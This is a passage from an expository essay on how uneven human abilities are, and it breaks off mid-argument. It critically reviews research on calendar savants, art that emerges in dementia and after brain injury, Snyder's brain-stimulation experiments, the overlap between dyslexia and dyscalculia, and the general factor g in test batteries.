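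The participants also decided for themselves whether they had a savant skill. They were asked whether they had abilities beyond those of the general population, so a highly intelligent autistic mathematician could say yes even if her mathematics was not much better than her other abilities. The researchers had recruited autistic people who could give consent and complete questionnaires unaided, so their findings may not apply to savants with severe intellectual disabilities.

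In a second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants, 10 other autistic people and 35 controls. None of the savants already had the skill. The training took about 35 minutes and covered only dates in 2015, with rules like those in the worked example. In the final test, the controls got about 77% of the questions right, the savants about 74% and the other autistic people 58%, but these differences were not statistically significant. On the harder questions, the savants took nearly 18 seconds on average, compared with about 12 in each of the other groups.

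The result does not support the idea that savants pick up regularities more easily, at least when someone teaches them the rules. Hughes and colleagues interpret the savants' slowness as careful checking, which fits their greater need to get things just right. But the savants were no more accurate than the controls, so they may have found the questions harder. A preliminary arithmetic test showed no difference between the groups, but it was so easy that every group averaged at least 19 out of 20.

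In two and a half weeks, DG's accuracy for calendar dates in 1993 rose from 37% to 95.5%, and a few years later he could answer for 1985 to 2007. He then lost interest in calendars and began memorising American highway maps and the weather in various cities. His improvement is a clear counterexample to Snyder's (2009) argument in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* that savants read off information without active learning. Snyder believes that everyone has savant abilities in latent form.

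### How much general competence a savant needs

The case of L.E. is good evidence that a skill can develop without general competence. Iavarone and colleagues found that L.E. had severe deficits in every area of thinking they tested, yet he named the weekdays of dates in past and future decades far more accurately than he could have by guessing. Anyone who heard only his answers would probably have overestimated his other abilities.

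He may still have learned in an ordinary way. The controls in the training experiment became fairly good at naming weekdays in little more than half an hour, though only for dates in a single year. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (2013) names two distinguished mathematicians, A. C. Aitken and John Conway, as calendar calculators without a disability. Cowan also compared savants with a professor, who equalled the best of them on dates as remote as the year 820,000. But the professor had trouble naming years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, while the more able savants listed many in order. This difference suggests that people can become equally good at naming weekdays while knowing the calendar in different ways. Cowan doubts that practice alone explains the skill.

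Ordinary learning, years of practice and some spared ability can together reasonably explain the skills of most calendar savants. This explanation is less well supported for artists and musicians, because nobody has taught a group of ordinary adults to draw like Wiltshire. Meilleur and colleagues tested whether people with musical or artistic talents had unusually sharp perception. People with a talent for drawing were no more likely than those without one to have a peak in copying patterns. Musicians seemed more likely to have a peak in pitch, but the study included only about 40 people, so the difference could have been due to chance.

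Savants may still need a minimum level of general ability. In the survey by Howlin and colleagues, nobody whose parents reported an outstanding skill had a non-verbal IQ below 50. Even if 50 is a real minimum, it is far below average, and a person with that IQ can be unable to do many things that most people find easier than naming the weekday of a past date.

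## Skills that appear after brain injury, and attempts to induce them

Most savants have had their skills since childhood, but a few adults start to paint, compose or write only after a brain disease or injury. Some researchers think that these people always had the ability and that the damage released it. If so, other people may have hidden abilities too. But the damage might instead change people's interests, and they might then learn the new skill in the usual way.

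### Art in frontotemporal dementia

Much of the evidence comes from frontotemporal dementia, a group of diseases that gradually destroy the frontal and temporal lobes and mainly affect behaviour and language. The neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues interviewed 69 people with the disease about their visual abilities for *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998). Five had become visual artists in the early stages of the disease. Four of the five had a form that damages the front of the temporal lobes but spares much of the frontal lobes. The new artists had severe problems with language and social behaviour but kept their visual skills. Such interviews can show that someone has started making art, but not how well that person could have drawn ten years earlier.

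Miller also took part in a much larger search, which found a lower rate. Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, searched the medical records of 689 patients for new artistic skill, a large increase in output or a change of style. They found 17 such patients, or 2.5%. Only eight of the 17 were new to art, while seven had shown some interest in it before and two were already artists whose style had changed.

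One neurologist decided which patients belonged in the group. Two other raters, who did not know the outcome, checked a sample of 68 patients and mostly agreed. They did not assess how good the art was, and the researchers had no measure of anyone's skill before the illness.

The 17 patients were 65 on average, an age at which many healthy people retire and take up a hobby. It is hard to say whether 2.5% is high without knowing how many healthy people start to paint at that age. But free time alone would not explain why the rate was higher in the semantic variant, in which people lose the meanings of words (6.7%, or 8 of 120), than in all the other types of the disease (1.6%, or 9 of 569).

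De Souza, Guimarães and colleagues (2014), in *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind*, asked 12 professional artists to rate one patient's drawings without telling them that she was ill. The patient, 83, was a former dentist's secretary who had never been especially interested in art. As her dementia progressed, she developed rigid habits and began to draw compulsively.

The 12 artists gave 20 of her drawings an average of 6.6 out of 10 for creativity, but they disagreed widely, with individual averages ranging from 3.2 to 9.6. One compared the drawings to those of a six-year-old daughter. Two artists have identical averages on all nine scales in the published table, which is probably a copying mistake. The set included no drawings from before her illness and none by healthy beginners, so the ratings cannot show that dementia improved her drawing.

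### New talents after a head injury

The evidence from head injuries is weaker. Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues (2021), in *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury*, describe a 40-year-old man who damaged both frontal lobes and his left temporal lobe in an all-terrain vehicle accident. A few months later he became interested in art, and over the next three years he painted, composed music, wrote poetry, rapped, started a radio talk show and cooked elaborate meals. He said he had never practised painting before. His physician judged the pictures outstanding, and he and his wife vouched for the cooking. Nobody had measured his skills before the accident, and the report includes no blind rating of his work.

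Michael Hoffmann, one of the physicians who wrote that report, later led a study of 73 people with head injuries. In *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, Hoffmann, King and Ross (2026) found what they called superlative abilities in nine of the patients. These included visual art, stand-up comedy, architecture, fluency in five languages and, in one case, clairvoyance. Another patient produced work in a new language and music with the help of AI.

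Some of these claims rested only on the patient's word. For others the researchers had paintings or published books, which prove that the patient made them but not that the injury had improved the patient's skill. Many of the injuries had happened years or decades earlier, so the patients had had plenty of time to learn. The researchers had no comparison group, and they reported no pre-injury measurements of skill and no blind ratings. The patients had also been referred to a specialist clinic, so nine in 73 is not a good estimate of how often a new talent follows a head injury.

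### Snyder's latent-capacity hypothesis

Snyder, who worked at the Centre for the Mind in Sydney, proposed a mechanism that would explain both these patients and developmental savants. To recognise a dog, the brain must work out edges, shading and proportions. Snyder argues that once the brain has identified the dog, it keeps those details out of awareness, because the label is usually all people need. Someone who then draws a dog from memory draws a general idea of one. Snyder's account is that savants have "privileged access" to the details because the brain processes that normally hold them back have failed.

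Snyder thinks the front of the left temporal lobe does much of this holding back. This area is important for understanding what words and objects mean, and many of the dementia patients who took up art had damage there. His other arguments are that savants in different cultures excel in the same few areas, that skills sometimes appear suddenly in people with no history of them, and that acquired skills can fade as a patient recovers.

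The mechanism would explain drawing better than some other savant skills. A person who looks at a dog takes in its proportions, so the information needed to draw it is already available. But calendar savants such as DG can't get the weekday of 18 September 1987 from their senses. They have to learn something about calendars first, and removing an inhibition could at most make that knowledge easier to access.

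The hypothesis predicts that briefly reducing activity in a healthy person's left anterior temporal lobe will produce savant-like skills within minutes, without practice, and that the skills will disappear when the effect wears off. Snyder believes that everyone has these skills, which suggests that the method should work on everyone, but he says that many things could prevent it from working and that other brain networks may be involved. These caveats are reasonable, but they mean that a failed experiment would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

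### Experiments on healthy volunteers

Snyder and his colleagues tested the prediction with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that cause small electric currents in the brain beneath it. Slow pulses, at about one per second, usually reduce activity there briefly.

The first experiment, reported in *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003), involved 11 right-handed male students, eight of whom also had placebo stimulation. They had a minute to draw a dog, a horse or a face from memory before, during and just after 15 minutes of pulses, and again 45 minutes later. Four of the 11 changed their drawing style considerably. Only two of those four also had the placebo, which did not change how they drew. One participant said he could hardly recognise the drawings as his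 own.

The proofreading test had clearer right answers than the drawing test, since a new drawing style is not necessarily a better one. The students read familiar proverbs in which a word such as "the" appeared twice in a row, a mistake that most readers miss because they already know what the proverb says. Two students caught noticeably more of these mistakes during the pulses or just after them, and did worse again 45 minutes later. Both were among the four whose drawings had changed, and neither improved with the placebo. Snyder had predicted this improvement, but only these two students showed it.

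The 2006 experiment on estimating numbers provides better evidence. Twelve people saw between 50 and 150 dots on a screen for a second and a half, too briefly to count them, and guessed how many there were. They made 20 guesses before the pulses, 20 just after and 20 an hour later. They also had a placebo session. According to The Psychologist, the equipment made the same noises in that session but delivered only weak pulses to a different part of the brain. Ten of the 12 people guessed more accurately just after the real pulses, and eight of the ten were less accurate again an hour later. None of those eight showed the same rise and fall in the placebo session.

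This result is unlikely to be due to chance. Each session had three rounds, so someone who was guessing would have a one in three chance of doing best just after the real pulses, and a two in three chance of not doing best at the same point in the placebo session. The probability of both is 2/9. The probability that at least eight of 12 people would show this pattern is about 0.12%, close to the 0.1% that Snyder gives. The calculation assumes that the researchers decided to look for this pattern before they saw the data.

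Strong pulses near the temple can make the face twitch, so some participants may have improved because they knew which session was real and tried harder. The improvement was also modest by savant standards. One participant got better at estimating, which most people can do roughly. The number of guesses within five of the right answer rose from three out of 20 to ten. Snyder compares this with a report of autistic twins who saw matches fall on the floor and both said "111", which was exactly right.

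In 2009, Jason Gallate and colleagues used the pulses to reduce false memories. People often "remember" things they never saw because those things fit with what they did see. Fourteen people studied some material, received pulses to the left anterior temporal lobe and then took a memory test. Snyder reports that they had 36% fewer false memories, while their memory for what they had seen was unaffected. This useful improvement need not involve a hidden skill. If the pulses weakened people's grasp of how the items were related in meaning, they would make fewer mistakes based on those relationships.

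Richard Chi and Snyder used a different technique in a 2012 experiment on the nine-dot problem, in which people try to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people fail because they keep their lines inside the square. According to Scientific American's *Tapping Your Inner Rain Man*, Chi and Snyder passed a weak current through the head to reduce activity on the left side of the brain and increase it in the right anterior temporal lobe. They compared people's attempts with and without the current and concluded that it helped. Because the current affected both sides at once, the experiment cannot show that removing an inhibition on the left was responsible. Savants are also not known for solving such puzzles, so a better success rate would be evidence of more flexible thinking and only indirectly of a savant skill.

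### Tests by other researchers

Snyder called this evidence preliminary in 2009 and asked for independent replications. A separate group in Adelaide had already tried one. In *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain*, Young, Ridding and Morrell gave magnetic stimulation to 17 people and found that five improved in savant-type skills, with gains in memory, drawing, mathematics and calendar calculation.

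Five of 17 people, or 29%, is close to the 36% whose drawings changed in Snyder's first experiment. But testing several skills gives each person several chances to improve by luck. If each person took four unrelated tests and had a 10% chance of doing noticeably better on any one of them by luck, the chance of improving on at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and about six of the 17 would seem to have gained a skill. Five improvements are therefore weak evidence of an effect unless improvements were much rarer without the pulses. The other 12 people did not improve, which weakens the claim that everyone has these skills.

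In *Role of the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in shape recognition*, Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues (2024) found that magnetic pulses to the left temporal lobe could make drawing from memory worse. They showed 18 healthy people geometric designs for ten seconds each and asked them to draw the designs from memory, once with the pulses and once with only a recording of the clicks the pulses make. In the 16 people whose drawings they could score, the pulses reduced accuracy on complex designs but made no clear difference to simple ones.

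Okamoto and colleagues stimulated a place further back in the temporal lobe than Snyder did and used abstract designs, so this was not a repeat of Snyder's experiment. The effect was also weak. They report a p-value of 0.04 for the complex designs, but the usual two-sided test on their figures gives about 0.07. Blood oxygen next to the coil rose during the pulses, so the stimulation may not have suppressed that area. The experiment is a reason to doubt that disturbing the left temporal lobe helps drawing in general, but it is weak evidence about the particular area Snyder had in mind.

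### Motivation, practice and earlier talent

Many of the patients seem to have developed an intense desire to make art. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (Didic, De Anna and colleagues, 2026) describes Patrick, a physiotherapist whose behaviour began to change at 53. He collected shells and shiny scraps, sometimes from around rubbish bins, and sewed or glued them onto hats, shoes and clothes. Didic and colleagues suggest that his disease weakened the influence of social rules and strengthened his urges. The review *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* also describes patients who had shown little interest in art and now spend hours at the easel.

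Gradual improvement is easier to explain by learning than by the release of a hidden skill, since someone who draws every day will probably improve. The man with the head injury kept improving for three years, and the retired secretary's later drawings scored higher than her earlier ones on every scale. De Souza and colleagues attribute her higher scores partly to her compulsive practice, but the increase was statistically significant only for abstraction, novelty and obsessiveness, and not for technique, where one would most expect practice to help.

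Changes in style can also look like gains in skill. People with dementia may repeat patterns because they cannot stop, choose odd subjects because they have lost their inhibitions, or simplify a scene because they can no longer plan it. The artists who rated the secretary's drawings often noticed the repetition and thought it improved the composition. Two patients in the Friedberg study sculpted animals of no recognisable species. A viewer might admire such a sculpture as a deliberate abstraction, but the sculptor may have forgotten what distinguishes one animal from another.

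De Souza and colleagues report that people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia did worse than healthy people on a standard creativity test, which asks for many varied and unusual ideas. This suggests that losing frontal inhibition does not generally make people more creative. Results for injuries at the very front of the brain conflict. De Souza and colleagues cite a study in which such patients gave less original answers, while *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* describes another in which they did better on creativity tasks. These tests may not measure what makes someone a good painter, and de Souza and colleagues knew of no patient with a new artistic talent who had taken one.

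Earlier talent is also hard to rule out. Many adults have not drawn seriously since school, so neither they nor their families know how good they could be. A patient who paints well at 65 might have painted just as well at 40, given a reason to start. That would be an ordinary hidden ability, and it would not mean that everyone else has it too. Friedberg and colleagues compared brain scans of one woman from before and after she took up painting, and found that activity in several visual areas had increased. But they had no comparable patient who had not taken up painting, and painting might have caused the increase rather than resulted from it.

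Published cases are a poor guide to how common new talents are after brain damage, as they are for its other effects. De Souza and colleagues found 53 published patients whose art had changed, survived or deteriorated after a neurological disease, and in 18 of them the artistic activity was new. The Friedberg study reduces this problem by starting from a whole clinic's patients. It also provides the best evidence against the idea that brain damage alone releases hidden skill. The patients who took up art did not differ detectably in brain damage from 51 similar patients who did not take it up. If the damage were enough to release artistic ability, many more of those 51 should have become artists. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that a patient may also need existing talent or encouraging surroundings.

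The new artists did score higher on a general test of mental function (27.1 out of 30, compared with 22.7 for the others), so they may simply have been well enough to take up something new. *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000) compared 12 patients who had gained or kept a musical or visual ability with 46 who had not, and found that the 12 did better on visual tasks and worse on verbal ones. People who can no longer follow a conversation but still see and draw well have a good reason to turn to pictures.

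A new interest, followed by practice with abilities the disease had spared, can therefore explain most of the patients' art. The stimulation experiments give some support to a narrower version of Snyder's idea, that people sometimes notice details better when the brain relies less on meaning. They do not show that everyone could draw like Stephen Wiltshire or name the weekday of any date. Whether or not the disease revealed a hidden talent, the dementia patients are still good evidence that abilities can vary independently, because some of them learned to make art while losing the meanings of words.

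## Specific learning disorders: how specific they are

Dementia and head injuries change abilities that people already have, whereas dyslexia and dyscalculia affect how children acquire them. Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty in learning to read, and dyscalculia in learning arithmetic. The names suggest that only one ability has failed to develop normally. If so, most dyslexic children should be no worse at arithmetic than their classmates.

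### Why the comparison with IQ was dropped

Clinicians used to diagnose a learning disorder by comparing a child's attainment with the child's IQ, in order to pick out children whose difficulty was unexpected. A bright child who cannot read seems to have a more specific problem than a child who learns everything slowly, whose slow progress in reading seems to need no separate explanation.

Comparing reading scores with IQ could give odd results. Suppose a clinic's IQ and reading tests both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the clinic diagnoses a reading disorder only if a child's reading score is at least 22 points below their IQ. A girl with an IQ of 125 and a reading score of 100 qualifies, although she reads as well as the average child. A boy with an IQ of 90 and a reading score of 70 is among the worst 3% of readers, but he doesn't qualify because his gap is only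 20 points.

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's new diagnostic manual, DSM-5, dropped the required gap between IQ and attainment. Moll, Kunze and colleagues (2014), in *Specific Learning Disorder*, explain that poor readers with and without the gap had similar symptoms and underlying weaknesses, and responded similarly to teaching. The manual now has a single diagnosis, specific learning disorder, and the clinician specifies whether it affects reading, writing or mathematics. The child's attainment must be well below average for their age, and an intellectual disability must not be the cause.

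Under the old rule, a dyslexic child was by definition much worse at reading than at the tasks in an IQ test. Now a child with an IQ of 80 and poor results in most subjects can qualify, so a diagnosis of dyslexia alone is weak evidence that the child's abilities are uneven.

### How a cut-off creates pure cases

Reading ability varies continuously, with no natural gap between dyslexic children and the rest. Wagner, Zirps and colleagues (2020) say in *The Prevalence of Dyslexia* that this is one reason nobody has been able to establish how common dyslexia is. Researchers have to choose a cut-off, and a child who falls just below it in reading and just above it in arithmetic will look like a pure case of dyslexia.

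The number of children who seem to have a problem with only reading or only arithmetic depends on how strongly the two skills correlate. *The Association Between Arithmetic and Reading Performance in School* (Singer and Strasser, 2024) combined results from 68 samples, with nearly 59,000 pupils, and found an average correlation of 0.55. If scores on both tests follow a normal curve with that correlation, and a researcher counts anyone at least one standard deviation below the mean as impaired, about 42% of poor readers will also be poor at arithmetic. The other 58% will seem to have only a reading problem, and this share rises to 69% with a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations. The calculation assumes only that the two skills are imperfectly correlated, so many children would seem to have a problem with reading alone even if there were no separate disorders.

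### What school surveys found

Landerl and Moll (2010), in *Comorbidity of learning disorders*, tested 2,586 elementary school children. With a cut-off of one standard deviation below average, 37% of the poor readers were also poor at arithmetic; with a cut-off of 1.5, 26% were. If the two difficulties were unrelated and scores followed a normal curve, these figures would be about 16% and 7%.

Moll's later study covered 1,633 pupils in and around Munich. The children had three minutes to mark simple sentences as true or false, wrote down dictated words, and had two minutes for each kind of calculation to do as many sums as they could. The arithmetic test had no word problems, which would have penalised poor readers twice. The table compares the number of children with both a reading and an arithmetic deficit with the number expected by chance. The last column gives the ratio expected if scores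 followed a normal curve with a correlation of 0.55.

| Cut-off (standard deviations below the mean) | Expected by chance | Observed | Observed ratio | Ratio for a correlation of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 87 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.25 | 13 | 41 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 25 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The ratios of observed to chance overlap are close to those expected for two ordinary, moderately correlated skills. They rise at stricter cut-offs because chance overlap shrinks faster than observed overlap. Some children may still have a distinct disorder, but the amount of overlap is not evidence of one.

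In both surveys, poor arithmetic remained closely linked to poor spelling at stricter cut-offs, while its overlap with poor reading fell. The researchers suggested that arithmetic and spelling difficulties might have a shared biological basis. The falling overlap with reading needs no special explanation, though, because overlap falls at stricter cut-offs even when the correlation between two skills is fixed.

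Moll and colleagues also checked how many children with a single deficit had come close to having a second. With the cut-off at 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, 53% of poor readers had no other deficit. When the researchers also required the children's other scores to be no more than one standard deviation below the mean, only 36% qualified. For children with poor arithmetic, the figure fell from 49% to 26%. Even these children could be below average in other subjects, since a score 0.9 standard deviations below the mean counted as normal.

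The study measured attainment only once, so low scores did not necessarily reflect a lasting disorder. Some of the lowest scorers would probably have done better on another day. But the study avoided a problem with research on children seen at clinics. Children with several difficulties are more likely to be referred, so overlap may be more common in clinics than in schools. In *Associations Between Language, Speech Sound, and Learning Disorders*, a recent study of children with learning disorders, about 75% had more than one, and nearly half had disorders of reading, spelling and mathematics together. Only 2.1% had a reading disorder alone.

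*Inferencing Skill and Attentional Control* reports that a meta-analysis by Joyner and Wagner found that students with a mathematics disability are twice as likely as others to have a reading disability. This is lower than Landerl and Moll's estimate of four to five times, but the two may be compatible, because looser cut-offs give lower ratios.

The size of the overlap can also depend on which disorder one starts from. According to *Prevalence of risk for dyslexia, risk for dyscalculia, and their comorbidity*, most studies find that dyslexia is more common among children with dyscalculia than dyscalculia is among children with dyslexia. Within any one survey, the children with both difficulties belong to both groups, so they make up a larger share of the smaller group.

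### Generalist genes

Twin studies help explain why the difficulties overlap. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' reading scores correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.6, meaning that genetic differences account for about 60% of the variation in reading scores.

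Researchers can apply the same method to two skills at once by correlating one twin's reading with the other twin's arithmetic. Suppose this correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Genes then contribute 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4, to the correlation between reading and arithmetic. If both skills have a heritability of 0.6, their genetic correlation is 0.4 / √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.67. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean that exactly the same genetic influences affect both skills, and 0 would mean that the influences are unrelated.

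Plomin and Kovas (2005), in *Generalist Genes and Learning Disabilities*, reviewed three studies in which the genetic correlation between reading and mathematics ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. They concluded that many of the same genes affect ability in different school subjects, and called them "generalist genes". They also found that disabilities were about as heritable as ordinary differences in ability, as expected if most learning disorders are the low end of normal variation. Heritability was 0.52 for reading disability and 0.63 for ordinary differences in reading, and 0.61 and 0.63 respectively for mathematics.

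Kovas and Plomin (2007), in *Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, argue that genes mostly make abilities similar, while environments largely make them differ, especially experiences that children in the same family do not share. For example, a good mathematics teacher might help one twin and not the other. But twin studies usually count measurement error as part of this unshared environment, so some of the apparent separation between abilities may only be noise in the tests.

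Generalist genes also don't establish that reading and arithmetic use a single mechanism. A gene might affect memory, which both subjects require, or it might affect two unrelated parts of the brain. It could also make reading difficult, and a child who can't follow the textbook might then fall behind in mathematics.

### Shared and separate risks

In 2006 the psychologist Bruce Pennington proposed that each developmental disorder results from several risk factors acting together rather than from a single deficit. In this multiple-deficit model, some risk factors affect several skills and others affect mainly one. Two dyslexic children may therefore have the same reading score for different reasons, and only one of them may also have trouble with arithmetic.

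A simplified model shows how the risks could combine. Suppose one shared factor accounts for 55% of the variation in both reading and arithmetic, and a separate factor for each skill accounts for the rest. The correlation between the two skills is then 0.55. A child who is average on the shared factor will read at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean only if their reading factor is at least 2.2 standard deviations below average, which is true of about one child in 80. If the child is one standard deviation below average on the shared factor, the reading factor need be only 1.1 standard deviations below average, which is true of about one child in eight. Many poor readers will therefore be somewhat weak on the shared factor, which also affects their arithmetic.

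Early language difficulty is a good candidate for a risk factor shared by reading and mathematics disorders. Snowling, Moll and Hulme (2021), in *Language difficulties are a shared risk factor*, followed children from the age of three and a half, before formal lessons in reading and mathematics, until they were nine. Children with preschool language difficulties were about three times as likely as controls to develop a reading disorder and about four times as likely to develop a mathematics disorder. Their language difficulties began before they learned to read, so poor reading cannot have caused them. One possible link between language and arithmetic is that people store multiplication facts as words, as the triple-code model proposes.

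There is also evidence for separate factors. *Cognitive dimensions of learning in children (2020)* found that the severity of literacy problems was linked to phonological processing (the handling of speech sounds), and the severity of mathematics problems to executive control (which includes staying focused on a task).

Researchers can test the model by studying children who have both disorders. *Cognitive profiles of children with isolated and comorbid learning difficulties* sets out two possibilities. The first is that the disorders share some risks. Children with both should then have the weaknesses typical of each, but their combined weaknesses should be less severe than the sum of the two, because adding them would count a shared weakness, such as poor memory, twice. The second is that having both is a third disorder with its own cognitive profile.

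### Do diagnoses match cognitive profiles?

Astle, Holmes and colleagues, in *Annual Research Review*, point out that diagnoses largely determine whom researchers recruit and how they analyse the results. If researchers compare only "pure" dyslexic children with children who have no difficulties, they can easily get the impression that dyslexia has one distinctive profile. Researchers in Cambridge instead recruited children with a wide range of problems and grouped them by their test results. ACAMH's *The Centre for Attention Learning and Memory (CALM) approach to neurodevelopmental research* reports that children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) appeared in all four groups. Two of the groups had contrasting cognitive weaknesses but were equally far behind in school subjects.

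In *Transdiagnostic brain mapping in developmental disorders*, Siugzdaite, Bathelt and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns in the brain that corresponded to the cognitive profiles of 479 children, 337 of whom had come to the study because of learning-related problems. A computer program grouped the children by their cognitive scores and, separately, by the structure of their cortex. The two groupings were related, but children with the same kind of brain structure could have different cognitive problems.

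The researchers then mapped the connections in each child's brain and simulated damage to the map. Children whose networks depended heavily on a few highly connected regions, or hubs, had selective difficulties or none at all. Those whose networks depended less on hubs had the most widespread and severe difficulties. This suggests that the effect of a local weakness depends on how the rest of the brain is organised. However, this correlation cannot show whether the network caused the difficulties, and the damage was only simulated.

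More recent work also finds a poor match between diagnoses and profiles. *Mapping neurodevelopmental diversity in executive function* studied 566 children aged 8 to 18 and found three profiles of executive function, none of which corresponded directly to a diagnosis. A study reported in PsyPost's *Cognitive issues in ADHD and learning difficulties appear to have different roots* found that low cognitive scores were more closely associated with learning difficulties than with ADHD. That study defined learning difficulties by low academic scores, not by diagnoses of dyslexia or dyscalculia, so it is better evidence about poor attainment than about those disorders.

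### Why a child's difficulty is not like an adult's injury

Some children have reading problems that closely resemble those of brain-injured adults, such as trouble reading invented words or irregular ones. Researchers have often explained both by saying that one of the two reading routes was damaged in the adult and failed to develop in the child. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, object that this assumes "Residual Normality", meaning that everything else in the child's mind developed as usual. An adult's other abilities developed before the injury, but a child's are still developing, and the reading problem may affect them.

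Their main example is Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes severe difficulty with spatial tasks. People with the syndrome score in the normal range on standard face recognition tests, so researchers at first described this ability as spared. Closer study showed that they were better at faces they could identify from a single feature than at faces that required judging how the features were arranged. Control participants showed no such difference, and turning faces upside down affected them more. Unlike the brain-injured patient C.K., who kept his ordinary ability to recognise upright faces, people with Williams syndrome seem to have reached normal scores by another method.

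Another apparent dissociation disappeared in a larger study. Early research suggested that children with Williams syndrome had particular trouble with irregular past tenses such as "went", while children with specific language impairment had more trouble with regular ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker called this a "genetic double dissociation". But all children find irregular verbs harder at first, and children with Williams syndrome usually learn language late. Once researchers accounted for this delay, children with Williams syndrome showed no special difficulty with irregular verbs.

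Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used an artificial neural network to test whether the timing of damage matters. They trained it to form the past tenses of 500 invented verbs and removed connections either before or after training. Removing 2.5% of the connections after training reduced its accuracy on regular verbs from 100% to about 90%. They had to remove about 80% before training to get the same result. Damage before training did less harm because the network could then learn with its remaining connections, instead of losing knowledge it had already stored.

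Early damage was sometimes more harmful than later damage. Adding moderate amounts of random noise to a network's signals prevented an untrained network from learning anything but did much less harm to a trained one. In further simulations, an early problem in one part of a network also changed how other parts developed.

McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, used the same kind of network to produce a developmental double dissociation. One copy, which had lost 80% of its connections before training, learned to get 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of irregular ones. For another, the regular ending was often missing during training, as it might be for a child with a hearing problem. This network got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones. An undamaged network had learned both kinds perfectly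 without a separate system for either. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that the second network is realistic, since a real hearing problem would also affect irregular verbs.

Other researchers still think that developmental disorders can reveal the mind's components. Temple and Clahsen replied, in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003), that no disorder provides evidence of a fundamentally different mental organisation, and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that the brain's ability to compensate for some injuries shows how robust development is, so an early problem need not reorganise the whole mind. But Levine, Regier and Solomon (2002) doubt that Residual Normality was ever fully plausible. The face-recognition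 studies give researchers good reason not to assume Residual Normality, but they concern only one syndrome and do not show that it is always false.

Whatever the explanation, a child's reading and arithmetic can develop to different levels. If the two skills correlate at 0.55, about one in six children who read 1.5 standard deviations below the mean will be average or better at arithmetic. But the typical child with that reading score will score 0.8 standard deviations below the mean in arithmetic, worse than about 80% of children. A teacher who learns that a pupil is dyslexic therefore has good reason to check the pupil's arithmetic too.

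## Test batteries: how uneven ordinary people are

For more than a century psychologists have given people batteries of varied mental tests, and scores on almost every pair of tests correlate positively, as they do for reading and arithmetic. Most of the people tested had no brain injury, savant skill or learning disorder, so their scores are the best evidence of how uneven ordinary people's abilities are.

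### The positive manifold

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys' rankings in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell pitches apart. All 15 correlations were positive. The highest was 0.83, between Classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between pitch and music. Spearman concluded that these abilities shared something, which he called general intelligence, or g. He thought of it as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

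He found g by an early form of factor analysis, a method for finding a few unseen variables that could account for the correlations between many tests. Each test has a "loading", its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains. For example, if a vocabulary test had a loading of 0.7 on g, g would explain 49% of the variation in its scores.

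Spearman's sample was small. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll applied the same kind of analysis to more than 460 existing sets of test results. He arranged abilities in three levels, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as memory and processing speed above them, and g at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes wide agreement on a hierarchy of this kind.

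In most published estimates, g explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on test batteries. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, put it at nearly half. The figure describes differences between people, not how much of any one person's thinking is general, and it would be the same if g were only a convenient summary of the scores.

When the explained share is 40%, a person's score on a new test can also differ a lot from what their earlier scores suggest, even after many tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, people's averages on 32 tests will predict only 38% of the variation in their scores on a 33rd.

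### The gap between a person's best and worst scores

In 2003, David Schretlen and colleagues gave 15 tests to 197 healthy adults aged 20 to 92, which produced 32 scores per person. To measure how uneven each person's abilities were, they converted the scores to z-scores and subtracted the person's lowest from their highest.

The gap ranged from 1.6 standard deviations for the most even person in the study to 6.1 for the least even, and it was more than 3 for 66% of people. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a gap of 3 is like scoring 80 on one test and 125 on another. The same person would seem rather slow or bright depending on which score you saw.

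People of above-average intelligence are uneven too. *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability in healthy individuals with high average intelligence* (2013) reports on 46 well-educated people who took intelligence, memory and other tests. Even after the researchers adjusted for outlying scores, everyone's highest and lowest scores were at least one standard deviation apart. After corrections for factors such as age and education, 59% had at least one score in the range the researchers defined as impaired, 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

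### How the two findings fit together

As the invented scores of Ana, Ben and the others showed, a person can do much better on one of two correlated tests than on the other. Some simple arithmetic, which does not come from Schretlen's paper, extends this to a whole battery and shows that the usual correlations should produce gaps about as large as the ones he found. Suppose that every pair of tests in a battery correlates at r, and that each of a person's z-scores is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test:

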